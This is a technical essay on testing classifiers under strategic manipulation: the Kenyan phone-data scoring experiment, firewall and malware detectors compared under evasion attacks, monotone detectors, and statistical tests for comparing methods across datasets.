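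Varying the share of people who respond is useful because some never learn the rule or don't care enough to act on it. Lv and colleagues supply the network with simulated manipulated examples, which avoids retraining it every time people change their behaviour. Simulating these examples requires a guess about how people will manipulate their features, so evidence about real responses is still needed.

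### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured the costs of manipulation instead of assuming them. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how people used their phones. Kenyan digital lenders calculate credit scores from similar data, and some borrowers have learned to game them. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants based on a predicted personal characteristic, such as income.

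The payment rose or fell with each recorded behaviour rather than at a threshold, so everyone had a reason to change their behaviour a little. The researchers assumed that each additional change costs more than the one before. If a rule pays β cents per action and the cost parameter for that action is k, the typical best response is to add β/k actions a week.

To estimate k, the researchers randomly assigned people to payments for single behaviours, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, and compared these weeks with weeks in which behaviour didn't affect pay. Texts were much easier to manipulate than calls. The later estimates in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) put k at 0.035 for texts sent, 0.48 for calls made and 1.11 for calls received. At these values, a payment of one cent per action would lead a typical person to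 send about 29 more texts a week but make only two more calls.

The researchers then ran contests between two kinds of rule. One contest offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that the participant was a high earner. The standard rule came from LASSO, a form of linear regression that discards the less useful features. The strategy-robust rule minimised the error expected after people had responded to it. The researchers randomly chose which rule applied to each participant, and whether the participant saw the formula and an earnings calculator or only the goal of the contest.

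High earners in the study sent fewer texts, so the standard income rule deducted 0.395 cents for every text sent. The robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents per text, so people would be expected to cut their texts by three a week instead of about 11.

The researchers measured error as the root mean squared difference between what a participant received and what the participant's real characteristic called for. In the 2020 version, disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%, from $4.00 to $4.93. Disclosing the robust rule raised its error by 13%, from $3.80 to $4.31. Switching from a secret standard rule to a disclosed robust one therefore raised the error by 8%, from $4.00 to $4.31.

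These first estimates were very uncertain. The increase of $0.93 for the standard rule had a standard error of $0.72. The 2025 version includes more contests from the same experiment, and its estimates are more precise. Disclosure again raised the standard rule's error by 23%, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points, and the disclosed robust rule was 9.3% worse than the secret standard rule, with a standard error of 4.2 points. The agreement between the versions is reassuring but not a replication, because they share participants and much of the data.

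### What a simulation would have predicted

The experiment also shows that testing a rule with the cost model used to train it can be misleading. Before looking at the contests, one can use the estimated costs to predict each rule's error after disclosure. The table gives the errors from the 2025 version, averaged over all contests.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Secret, measured | $3.78 | $3.71 |
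| Disclosed, predicted from the estimated costs | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Disclosed, measured | $4.64 | $4.13 |

In a simulation, the robust rule would have cut the error by 48%, but with real people it cut the error by 11%. The prediction for the robust rule was close, but the standard rule did far better than predicted. The cost model therefore ranked the two rules correctly but greatly exaggerated the difference between them. It came from a careful experiment with the same population, so simulations with invented costs deserve even less trust.

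People also didn't respond as consistently as the best-response formula assumes. When participants in a contest knew the formula, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, but only 17% did so by a statistically significant amount. When they knew only the goal, 61% of the changes went in the wrong direction. Participants trying to look like high earners without seeing the formula tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, which lowered their pay.

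That is an argument for keeping the rule secret, but it may not stay secret. Björkegren and colleagues mention a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule and took $30,000 in one day. Companies often respond by retraining the rule on recent behaviour. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, repeated retraining came close to the robust rule after about four rounds. Further rounds made the retrained rule worse again, slightly for income and severely for intelligence.

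Measuring costs by experiment is expensive, so the researchers also asked 171 people, some of them experts, how much they expected Kenyans to change each behaviour for a given payment. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, in a simulation of the income contest, a rule based on the survey achieved about four fifths of the improvement that the measured costs allowed. For intelligence, the survey-based rule achieved none of the improvement, so a designer can't tell in advance when rough estimates will help.

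### Weak predictions and selected contests

The Kenyan phone data explained less than 3% of the variation in either income or intelligence. Paying everyone the same amount, which nobody can manipulate, would therefore have raised the error in the income contest by little more than 1%. Disclosure raised the standard income rule's error by about 3.5%, which is more than the phone data had reduced it. That comparison is uncertain, however, because the standard errors were about $0.20 on errors of about $3.60. The robust rule's 5% lead over the standard rule in the disclosed income contest could also easily be due to chance. Its lead is statistically significant only in the average over all contests.

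Weak predictions also limit manipulation. If a feature predicts income poorly, the rule gives it a small weight, and people gain little by changing it. The 2020 results fit this explanation. Disclosure increased the standard rule's error by 3% for intelligence and 19% for income, but by 58% for an index of phone activity. That index measured how much participants had called and texted in their first week, so the phone data predicted it much better, and participants earned more for each call and text under the rule. Most of the 23% average increase came from this one contest of the three. A lender with better predictions might lose more from disclosure than the average suggests.

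When choosing contests, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) preferred characteristics for which the standard and robust rules differed noticeably. They acknowledge in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that this tends to select rules more sensitive to manipulation. The choice makes sense in an experiment designed to detect a difference, but the average lead of 11% may be larger than it would be for characteristics picked at random.

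A power cut and a fault in the app also kept some participants from uploading data, and the researchers later lost a week of results to a server failure. The contests used preliminary cost estimates, but this probably made little difference, because under the final cost model the typical robust rule still achieved 90% of the improvement possible with the best rule.

Despite these limits, the Kenyan results are much stronger evidence than a simulation with assumed costs, because people in the contests could respond in ways the model did not include.

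### What honest applicants have to pay

Accuracy doesn't measure the cost to the people being classified. In the bank example, thresholds of 63 and 65 are equally accurate, but the applicant with a score of 61 has to pay twice as much to reach 65. At a threshold just below 66, the cost would be almost 100 euros, and the loan would hardly be worth having.

Levanon and Rosenfeld measure this with the social burden, a concept from Milli and colleagues. For each person who deserves a favourable decision, they take the lowest cost of getting one, then add up these costs. They also consider the average gain of all users after costs, and recourse, which a rejected person has if an affordable change would reverse the decision.

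On the credit card data, they added each of these measures in turn to the training objective and varied its weight. A small weight improved the measure considerably with little or no loss of accuracy. This is possible because many rules are about equally accurate, like the two thresholds, and ordinary training doesn't favour the one that is easier for applicants to meet. Of the three measures, social burden seems the most relevant to honest applicants, because the other two also improve when people who don't deserve a favourable decision can easily get one.

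The average burden doesn't show how much the burden differs between people. Suppose a second applicant also has a score of 61 and would repay, but has to pay 40 euros per point instead of 20, perhaps because of long working hours. At a threshold of 63, this applicant pays 80 euros and the first pays 40. At 65, the second applicant faces a cost of 160 euros and gives up, while the first still gets the loan. A simulation that gives everyone the same cost of 20 euros per point would count both as accepted.

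In Kenya, people who described their technical skills as advanced found manipulation about 9% easier than others did. But someone at the 90th percentile of ability to manipulate found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th, so comparing only the averages of the two skill groups would miss most of the inequality.

A more accurate rule may even exploit such differences. Björkegren and colleagues point out that if the people a rule is meant to select can manipulate a feature more easily than others, manipulation itself becomes a sign that someone belongs to that group. Their method then tends to put more weight on the feature. A lender could end up rewarding technical skill or free time because these correlate with repayment, and honest applicants who lack them would have to pay more or do without the loan. To detect this, a tester needs to report the burden and the rejection rate among good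 applicants separately for people who find manipulation easy and those who find it hard.

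## Comparing hand-written rules with learned ones

A bank that lends to everyone above a certain credit score can set that cutoff from experience or fit it to past loans. Most decision rules have more than one part, and experts may write some parts while an algorithm learns the rest. A tester who wants to know whether hand-written or learned rules hold up better against manipulation first has to decide which part to compare.

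### Features, weights and threshold

A rule that adds up points has three parts. The features are the conditions it checks, the weights are the points for each condition, and the threshold is the total at which the decision changes. People or algorithms can set each part separately.

Web application firewalls, for example, inspect requests to a website and block those that look like attacks. Many use the Core Rule Set, a public collection of text patterns written by security experts, who also gave each pattern a severity of 2 to 5 points. The firewall adds up the severities of the patterns that match a request and blocks the request if the total exceeds a threshold.

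| Decision rule | Features | Weights | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall with the Core Rule Set | Experts | Experts | Experts |
| The same firewall with fitted weights | Experts | Algorithm | Chosen for a given false-positive rate |
| Lowd and Meek's spam filters | Words from the messages | Algorithm | Chosen to block 10% of legitimate mail |
| A list of malware signatures | Experts | None, as one match is enough | None |

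If two rules differ in several parts, comparing them doesn't show which part caused the difference in their results. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) tested detectors of malicious Python packages, with each detector set to flag 1% of harmless ones. GuardDog, a tool based on static rules, caught 6.6% of the malicious packages, while a learned detector using XGBoost caught 95.3%. After the researchers disguised the malicious code, GuardDog caught 1.0% and XGBoost 24.3%.

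XGBoost outperformed the hand-written rules by a wide margin, but people also designed the features it used. These almost 400 features included counts of security-related function calls, suspicious sequences of actions and known methods of disguise. The gap could come from better features, better weights or both. Training XGBoost on GuardDog's own rules would have isolated the effect of the weights.

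### Equal false-positive rates

A classifier's operating point is the threshold at which it runs. Testers usually state it as the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate cases that the classifier flags. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more legitimate cases. A ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold.

Which level of the Core Rule Set detects the most attacks depends on how the threshold is set. The rules come in four levels, each adding rules to the one below. A request's score is the sum of the severities of the rules it matches, and all severities are positive, so adding rules can't lower the score. At a fixed threshold, the highest level therefore detects at least as many attacks as the lowest. *ModSec-Learn* (Scano, Floris and colleagues, 2024) instead set the threshold at each level so that the firewall flagged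 1% of legitimate requests. The lowest level then detected 92.5% of attacks and the highest 68.6%, because the added rules also matched legitimate requests and the threshold had to rise.

The appropriate false-positive rate depends on who handles the false alarms. PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages, began a trial of malware scanning in 2020 and ended it two years later because it raised too many false alarms. Montaruli and colleagues examined 91,949 package releases over 37 days, or about 2,500 a day. A 1% false-positive rate would mean about 25 false alarms a day, so they set their detector to 0.1%. It found 2.48 malicious packages and raised 2.18 false alarms a day.

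For a company's security team, the same detector was set to a false-positive rate of 10%, because the company used only 1,596 packages. The team had to check 1.24 false alarms a day, or about 46 over 37 days. That is 3% of the packages, well below the intended 10%. The same threshold may give different false-positive rates on different collections, so the tester has to measure the rate again on new data.

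A hand-written score that adds up a few whole numbers has only a few possible thresholds, and none may give a false-positive rate of exactly 1%. Suppose one threshold flags 0.4% of legitimate requests and 50% of attacks, and the next one down flags 2.4% and 80%. The tester can flag each request that falls between the two thresholds with a probability of 30%. This gives a false-positive rate of 0.4 + 0.3 × 2.0 = 1.0% and a detection rate of 50 + 0.3 × 30 = 59%. Without this step, the tester would have to compare the hand-written rule's detection rate at 0.4% false positives with the learned rule's detection rate at 1%.

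### The same firewall rules with two sets of weights

*ModSec-AdvLearn* (Floris, Scano and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest comparison because it keeps the features fixed. It uses the 62 rules in the Core Rule Set against SQL injection, an attack in which somebody enters database commands where a website expects ordinary input. The features record which rules each request matches, and the methods compared differ only in how they turn these matches into a decision.

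The tests used two datasets. A program generated the legitimate requests in dataset A from a restricted grammar, while those in dataset B came from real traffic. Public security tools produced the attacks in both.

A search program manipulated each attack by making random changes to its text that preserved the attack's effect, and keeping those that lowered the firewall's score. It could query the firewall up to 2,000 times per attack. Floris and colleagues ran the search separately against each set of weights, so no version was tested on attacks designed for another. The legitimate requests stayed the same, so each version's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate also stayed the same.

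The table shows detection rates at that operating point. The learned weights come from a linear support vector machine, which is trained to leave a wide margin between the classes. The expert weights are from the level that worked best on unaltered attacks, which was level 2 on dataset A and level 1 on dataset B.

| Weights and rules | A, unaltered | A, manipulated | B, unaltered | B, manipulated |
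|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert weights, best level | 66.8% | 45.9% | 92.8% | 59.5% |
| Learned weights, same level | 83.0% | 59.9% | 92.8% | 69.9% |
| Learned weights, all rules | 86.8% | 64.0% | 99.4% | 69.9% |
| Learned weights, all rules, adversarial training | 85.3% | 82.6% | 99.3% | 93.5% |

Each row of the table shows the effect of a single change. On dataset A, replacing the expert weights with learned weights raised detection by 16 percentage points on unaltered attacks and 14 on manipulated ones. On dataset B, all six kinds of learned classifier detected 92.8% of unaltered attacks, the same as the expert weights, probably because the other 7.2% matched none of the level 1 rules. A classifier that reads only those rules cannot distinguish such attacks from a request with nothing suspicious in it, whatever its weights.

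Using all the rules solved that problem only when the weights were learned. With expert weights, detection on dataset B fell from 92.8% at level 1 to 75.7% with every rule active. Training could give low or zero weights to rules that often match legitimate requests, and the support vector machine used only 35 of the 62 rules.

Adversarial training added most of the resistance to manipulation, 19 points on dataset A and 24 on dataset B, with little or no loss in detection of unaltered attacks. These results support learning the weights, but mostly from manipulated examples. With ordinary training, the firewall still missed more than 30% of the manipulated attacks on each dataset.

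The published headline figures make the differences look larger. Floris and colleagues report a robustness gain of up to 85%, which is the relative increase from 45.9% to the 84.9% of their best nonlinear classifier. The absolute gain is 39 points. *ModSec-Learn* reports an improvement of more than 45% over the expert weights with all rules active, which is the worst setting for those weights. Over their best setting, the gain was 7 points. Floris and colleagues also call detection rates below 50% worse than random guessing, which is wrong at this operating point because flagging 1% of requests at random would catch only 1% of attacks.

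### What the retrained firewall had learned

For adversarial training, Floris and colleagues ran the search program against the trained classifier, added the manipulated attacks to the training data and retrained it. They then examined how manipulation affected each rule. More than a third matched less often, others were unaffected, and some matched only because the search program had altered the text.

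Before retraining, most of the positive weight was on rules the search program could evade. Afterwards, more of it was on rules the program couldn't evade or triggered by accident. Part of the gain therefore comes from recognising traces this program leaves. The test attacks were new, but they came from the same program. Someone who disguises attacks by other means may leave different traces or none, so the 82.6% and 93.5% are probably too high for attackers in general.

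The experts who set the severities had no comparable chance to study the search program. A fairer test would show them the same manipulated attacks and let them revise their weights, or would use a different attack program that was new to both sides.

### Even and uneven weights

Designers of early spam filters made weights harder to exploit without adversarial training. They used more even weights against attackers who could make only a few changes. With the earlier rule's weights of (3, 1), an input with a score of 2 is 0.5 from the boundary under L∞ and about 0.67 under L1. With weights of (2, 2), an input with the same score is also 0.5 away under L∞, but 1 away under L1.

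The same holds for rules that either match or don't. Say a firewall blocks any request that scores above 5, and an attack matches five rules whose points total 10. If the rules are worth 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 points, the attacker only has to avoid the first to bring the score down to 4. If every rule is worth 2 points, the attacker has to avoid three.

A designer can build this preference into training. The largest weight determines how far an L1 change can move a linear rule's score, so training against the worst L1 change amounts to penalising that weight. SecSVM, a support vector machine designed for this purpose, limits every weight. Designers can also set separate lower and upper limits for each feature's weight, as *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) describes. In the original Android experiments, reported in *Yes, Machine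 Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), an ordinary support vector machine's detection rate fell to 60% after two features were changed, while SecSVM's fell that far only after fifteen were changed.

Floris and colleagues tested a version of SecSVM on the firewall. With all rules and no adversarial training, it detected more manipulated attacks than the ordinary support vector machine on dataset B (98.3% compared with 69.9%) but fewer on dataset A (58.7% compared with 64.0%). With only the rules up to level 2, SecSVM detected 76.7% on dataset A, so the additional rules made it easier to evade.

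The theory behind even weights assumes that an attacker can switch each rule on or off separately, and that each switch uses up part of the total change allowed. In practice, one change to the text can stop several rules from matching. If a single change defeats three of the five rules in the example above, the even weights offer no more protection than the uneven ones. This may have happened on dataset A, although the published results don't establish it. Limiting the weights also reduced detection of unaltered attacks there, from 86.8% to 82.6%, because the limit applies to the most informative rules too.

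Evenly distributed weights increase the number of changes an attacker needs, so they do little to stop one who can make as many changes as necessary. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, let an attacker with full knowledge of the detector add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious Android app. Every malicious app that SecSVM had previously detected then evaded it, and the same happened with the ordinary linear detector.

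### Rules that added content cannot defeat

A monotone classifier withstands any number of added features, because adding a feature never lowers its suspicion score, however harmless the feature looks. A linear rule is monotone if none of its weights is negative. The spammers who padded their messages with innocent words relied on negative weights, so padding would not have helped them evade a monotone filter.

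The step from content to features must also be monotone. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that a detector is robust to a given set of changes if those changes can only increase its features, in a suitable sense, and its score never falls as the features increase. It also proves a converse, that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone one with some processing of the features.

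Monotonicity reduces detection performance, because harmless features can no longer lower a program's malware score. If a harmless app contains every feature of a malicious one, a monotone detector has to give the harmless app at least as high a score. Herzog and colleagues measured this loss on 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. They trained detectors on the first year, updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested them over the last 30 months. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, and higher is better.

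| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Neural network on a fixed list of features | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| Deep Sets | 48.1 | 38.4 |

Under the strongest attack, at least 96% of the malware that these ordinary detectors had caught evaded them, while none of it evaded the monotone detectors.

Deep Sets, the basis of Herzog and colleagues' own detector, loses about a fifth of its F1 but still does slightly better than the ordinary decision trees. It turns each feature into a list of numbers and keeps the highest value in each position. If a malicious feature gives (5, 1) and an added harmless one gives (2, 3), the result is (5, 3), so the addition lowers neither number. The monotone version then sums these numbers with positive weights.

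The new detector also reads every feature of an app, whereas the others use a fixed list of 10,000. For 32% of the malicious apps, some harmless app had all the same features from the fixed list and more. With all features included, the share was 3%. Part of the new detector's lead over older monotone ones therefore comes from its features. When Herzog and colleagues restricted it to the fixed list, its F1 was 35.0, still well ahead of the monotone trees. These F1 scores were not measured at equal false-positive rates, so the detectors may rank differently at the rate a particular user needs.

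Many hand-written rules are unintentionally monotone. The severities in the Core Rule Set are all positive, so matching another rule never makes a request look safer. Learned weights can be negative, and the retrained firewall had some negative weights that an attacker could exploit. But monotonicity protects only against additions, and attackers can also rewrite a request until a pattern no longer matches, so performance with the expert weights still fell from 66.8% to 45.9% under attack.

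### Signatures and learned malware detectors

Signature lists are the simplest monotone rules. A signature describes a pattern found in known malware, and a single match is enough to label a file malicious. Antivirus products commonly check signatures before they run a learned detector, so a tester can examine what the signatures add to the detector.

In *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) combined about 2,700 public signatures with learned detectors of Windows malware. Their attack copied content from legitimate programs into malicious files. The combined systems tended to detect more of these files than the learned detectors alone, for two reasons. The attack only added content, so it could not remove a pattern that already matched. The added fragments also sometimes matched a signature, even when the program they came from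 did not.

This is good evidence that learned detectors do not make hand-written rules obsolete. However, unlike the plain detectors, the combined systems included signatures and also trained their learned component only on files that the signatures did not recognise. A later study, *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026), found that training on less data did not improve robustness, which suggests that the signatures produced the gain.

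The 2025 signatures wrongly flagged 0.96% of the harmless files in one test set and 0.89% in another, and no threshold could lower those rates. Under an overall false-positive limit of 1%, this left the learned detector only 0.04 percentage points in the first test, or one or two of 4,162 harmless files. The combined system still performed about as well as the plain decision trees on that set, and better on the other, which contained newer malware. But it could not have met a false-positive limit of 0.1%.

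Ponte and colleagues had kept imprecise signatures because they thought removing them might unfairly favour the combined system. The precaution seems unnecessary, since the learned detectors had used the same training data to correct their errors. In the 2026 study, the researchers discarded every signature that caused a false alarm on the training files, and the remaining 236 caused a negligible number on the test files.

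### Attacks that know only one side

The benefit of signatures depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In 2026, Ponte and colleagues tested a system that combined signatures with two learned detectors, one that reads the file and one that observes the program running in an emulator. The signatures stopped about 75% of the manipulated files when the attacker ignored them, and about 25% when the attacker knew them and avoided adding content that matched.

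An attack optimised only against the learned detector would therefore make signatures look three times as effective as they are against an informed attacker. Some vendors store signatures on customers' computers, where attackers can extract them, so the lower figure is safer to plan with. Even that figure doesn't measure how much signatures improve the system, because the later stages might have caught some of the same files.

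The opposite mistake is to optimise an attack against the hand-written rules and then reuse the altered cases on the learned classifier. Floris and colleagues avoided both mistakes by running a separate search against each version of the firewall. Such attacks are equally strong only if the search gets useful feedback from both versions.

Suppose a file matches three signatures and the detector returns only "malicious" or "harmless". Removing one or two matches doesn't change the result, so a search that keeps only changes that lower the score makes no progress until all three are gone. If the detector instead added points for each match, the score would fall with each one removed. Ponte and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem with learned decision trees, whose scores change in steps. The attack's results on the trees were erratic even though they allowed it 500 queries, compared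 with 200 against a smoother support vector machine.

As with gradient masking, such a rule can appear robust even though a harmful change exists. To correct for this, the tester can give the search the number of matching signatures, or calculate the result exactly if the rule is simple enough. This bias probably has little effect on the firewall comparison, because with both expert and learned weights the score changes only when a rule starts or stops matching.

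### Tuning, thresholds and hindsight

The firewall comparison is also less even in how the weights were set. Floris and colleagues trained the learned weights on 20,000 labelled requests in dataset A and 40,000 in dataset B, drawn from the same sources as the test requests. They also tuned the training settings by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data to compare settings. For the expert weights, they tried every level and threshold but left the severities as supplied. *Enhanced Web Payload Classification Using WAMM* (2025) observes that the Core Rule Set often misses disguised attacks without extensive manual tuning.

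The comparison is still the right one for a website operator who would otherwise install the rules unchanged. But it doesn't show that an algorithm chooses better weights than an expert would with the same data. To test that, researchers would have to give experts the training requests and a fixed amount of time to change the severities and switch off rules.

Tuning can also favour a learned rule if it uses the test data. Montaruli and colleagues tried ten amounts of adversarial training on 122,398 PyPI releases and chose the one that performed best on those same releases. It detected 69.5% of the malicious packages, compared with 68.4% without adversarial training. The other nine all did worse than no adversarial training, so the small lead could easily be a result of picking the best of ten. The results on later releases, which played no part in the choice, are more convincing. The adversarially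 trained detector found 153 of 216 malicious packages in those releases, and the ordinary one found 147.

Comparing rules at their default thresholds can be just as misleading. In *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity*, Bertiger, Filar and colleagues (2025) compared email rules written by human experts with rules from a language-model system their company developed. They scored each rule by averaging the share of its flagged emails that were malicious and the share that were both malicious and missed by every other rule. For fake voicemail notifications, the human rule caught 304 malicious emails with 40 false alarms and scored 0.826, while the system's rule caught 6 with no false alarms and scored 0.917.

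The score does not account for how many attacks a rule misses, so a very narrow rule can score highest. The comparison also favoured the humans in one way, because they had studied a large collection of emails while the language-model system received a single example. Bertiger and colleagues call the comparison "somewhat apples to oranges". A rule that answers only yes or no has a single operating point, so to compare it with a learned classifier, the tester can set the classifier's threshold to give the same false-positive rate and see which catches more attacks.

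A comparison can also favour hand-written rules if they were written after the test malware appeared. Ponte and colleagues collected their signatures in April 2025, but tested them on malware from April 2022. Signature writers could have had up to three years to study the same files or close relatives of them, while the learned detectors had trained on malware from January 2022. The signatures may therefore look better than they would have in 2022. Using only signatures published before the test files appeared would test both approaches against new malware, as a defender would have to use them.

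## Combining results from several datasets

Results can differ greatly between datasets, as they did in the firewall comparison. Researchers who test on several datasets usually want one overall result, and how they combine the scores can determine which classifier ranks first.

Averaging the robust accuracies is the simplest method, but it ignores that each dataset has its own floor, set by always predicting the larger class, and its own ceiling, given by the matching bound. Suppose the floor and ceiling are 50% and 90% on dataset A, and 80% and 85% on dataset B. The gap between them is then 40 points on A and only 5 on B. Rescaling adjusts for this by subtracting the floor from each score and dividing by the gap.

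| | Dataset A | Dataset B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule X, robust accuracy | 70% | 84% | 77.0% |
| Rule Y, robust accuracy | 74% | 81% | 77.5% |
| Rule X, rescaled | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Rule Y, rescaled | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Y has the better raw average because dataset A's range is eight times as wide as B's, which leaves more room for large leads. After rescaling, X comes out ahead because Y barely outperforms a constant prediction on B.

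The drawback is that one percentage point now counts for 0.2 on B but only 0.025 on A. If B has 500 test cases, X's score of 84% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, or 0.33 after rescaling. Rescaling therefore magnifies chance differences on datasets with a narrow range. Rescaled scores also have no lower limit, so a classifier with 60% on B would get −4, which no result on A could offset.

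Raw averages are reasonable if the datasets are closely related. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, gives the example of medical records on one disease from several institutions. Demšar considers averages inappropriate for unrelated problems, partly because one extreme result can outweigh all the others.

### Nine tree learners on eight datasets

Vos and Verwer's 2022 comparison shows how much the floor matters. Most algorithms build a decision tree greedily, one threshold question at a time. Vos and Verwer's method, ROCT, instead uses a general-purpose solver to search for the whole tree that makes the fewest errors under attack. They tested six versions of ROCT against an ordinary tree learner and two greedy robust ones, their own GROOT and another group's TREANT. They used eight datasets with three perturbation budgets each, and gave each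 method 30 minutes per fit. The table shows five of the nine methods and adds a constant prediction.

| Method | Mean robust accuracy | Mean rank | Best or tied for best, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILP-warm (ROCT, starting from GROOT's tree) | 0.735 | 1.58 | 17 |
| LSU-MaxSAT (ROCT, another solver) | 0.729 | 2.13 | 13 |
| GROOT | 0.726 | 2.38 | 16 |
| TREANT | 0.692 | 5.17 | 7 |
| Constant prediction | 0.659 | – | – |
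| Ordinary tree | 0.388 | 8.92 | 0 |

MILP-warm beats the ordinary tree by almost 35 points, but a constant prediction would beat the same tree by 27. On the diabetes data, GROOT and the three ROCT versions with published individual scores all scored 64.9% at every budget, about the same as a constant prediction.

The constant prediction also affected the ranking directly. The solvers behind MILP-warm and LSU-MaxSAT can stop at any time and return the best tree so far. GROOT, TREANT and one other version of ROCT can't, so Vos and Verwer replaced their timed-out runs with a constant prediction. They attribute TREANT's low scores to the number of timeouts. The paper doesn't give that number, but for illustration, a learner that matched GROOT's 0.726 whenever it finished and timed out on half of its runs, spread evenly over the datasets, would average about 0.69, the same as TREANT.

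The penalty for a timeout also varies by dataset. It is close to zero on diabetes, but about 20 points on ionosphere at the smallest budget, where GROOT and MILP-warm reached 84.5%. The ranking is useful to someone who has half an hour per tree, but it doesn't show that TREANT's finished trees are less robust.

In *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer (2020) compared GROOT, TREANT, ordinary trees and a method by Chen and colleagues on 14 datasets. They reported no time limit. GROOT averaged 76.9% robust accuracy, TREANT 76.6%, Chen and colleagues' method 74.9% and ordinary trees 55.9%.

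On two of the 14 datasets, blood-transfusion and haberman, ordinary trees did exactly as well as GROOT. Vos and Verwer explain that useful features in these datasets have values more than 0.1 apart, and the perturbation budget was 0.1 for every dataset. Both datasets consist of whole numbers, such as a patient's age. If a tree splits on whether age is above 41.5, changing a patient's age by 0.1 does not change the branch the patient falls into.

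This explanation works only if the features were in their original units, and other scores suggest that they were. On banknote-authentication, GROOT scored 94.3% with a budget of 0.1 in 2020, but 68.4% with a budget of 0.09 in 2022, when all features ran from 0 to 1. On that scale, ordinary trees dropped to 62.7% on blood-transfusion with a budget of 0.03, well below what a constant prediction scores. The two ties in 2020 therefore show that the attack was too small to matter, and are little evidence of how robust ordinary trees are.

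### Ranks and the Friedman test

Ranking the methods on each dataset avoids the problem of unequal ranges. The best method gets rank 1, the next rank 2, and tied methods each get the average of their places. The table ranks three methods from the 2022 study on each dataset by their average score across the three budgets.

| Dataset | GROOT | LSU-MaxSAT | MILP-warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote-authentication | 70.0% (3) | 72.1% (2) | 72.4% (1) |
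| Blood-transfusion | 73.8% (3) | 76.2% (1) | 76.0% (2) |
| Breast-cancer | 82.0% (2) | 82.0% (2) | 82.0% (2) |
| Cylinder-bands | 67.3% (3) | 69.1% (2) | 70.2% (1) |
| Diabetes | 64.9% (2) | 64.9% (2) | 64.9% (2) |
| Haberman | 73.7% (3) | 74.2% (1.5) | 74.2% (1.5) |
| Ionosphere | 82.2% (1.5) | 80.3% (3) | 82.2% (1.5) |
| Wine | 66.7% (1) | 64.5% (3) | 66.5% (2) |
| Average rank | 2.31 | 2.06 | 1.63 |

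Ranks discard the size of each lead. GROOT's 0.2-point lead over MILP-warm on wine counts as much as MILP-warm's 2.2-point lead over GROOT on blood-transfusion. Win counts discard even more, because they don't distinguish second place from last.

The Friedman test checks whether average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. It assumes that the datasets are independent, and calculates how the ranks would vary if all the methods were equally good. For k methods with average ranks R₁ to R_k on N datasets, the statistic is

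$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\Big[\sum_j R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\Big].$$

In the example, this comes to 8 × (12.24 − 12) = 1.9, or 2.8 with the usual correction for ties. Significance at the 5% level requires about 6, so chance could easily explain the order of these three methods.

If the Friedman test does find a difference, a follow-up test looks for the methods responsible. In the Nemenyi test, two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are at least this far apart:

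$$\text{critical difference} = q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

The factor q grows with the number of methods because there are more pairs to compare. For three methods it is 2.343, which gives a critical difference of 1.17. The largest gap in the table is 0.69, which is below the critical difference.

Making fewer comparisons makes it easier to detect a difference. Demšar compared an untuned tree learner with three tuned versions on 14 datasets. The Friedman test was significant, but the Nemenyi test, which compares all six pairs, found no difference at the 5% level. Demšar then compared only the untuned version with each tuned one, using Holm's procedure. This compares the smallest of the three p-values with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05, stopping at the first that isn't significant. The p-values were 0.016, 0.019 and 0.607, so two of the tuned versions were significantly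 better. Researchers may limit the comparisons in this way only if they chose them before seeing the results.

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) describe another weakness of average ranks in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* The gap between two methods depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose a new method and an established one each win on 10 of 20 datasets. If three weaker variants of the new method join the comparison, and beat the established method only on the 10 datasets where the new one does, the new method ranks first on those datasets and second on the rest, for an average of 1.5. The established method ranks fifth and first, for an average of 3. This difference is significant under the Nemenyi test, although neither method beats the other more often. Six of the nine methods in the 2022 tree comparison were versions of ROCT, so its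 mean ranks need similar caution.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend follow-up tests that use only the results of the two methods being compared. The sign test counts how many datasets each method wins on, and assumes little more than that the datasets are independent. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also takes into account which winning margins are larger, so it detects differences more easily, but it assumes that margins on different datasets can be ranked by size and are distributed symmetrically.

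### How little eight datasets can show

For these tests, the sample size is the number of datasets, however many cases each one contains. With eight datasets, a method that wins on seven has a two-sided p-value of 0.07 in an exact sign test, so only eight wins are significant at the 5% level, although Demšar's table of critical values lists seven as enough. A method that is better on three quarters of all datasets has only a 10% chance of winning on all eight. With 30 datasets, the sign test would detect its advantage about 80% of the time.

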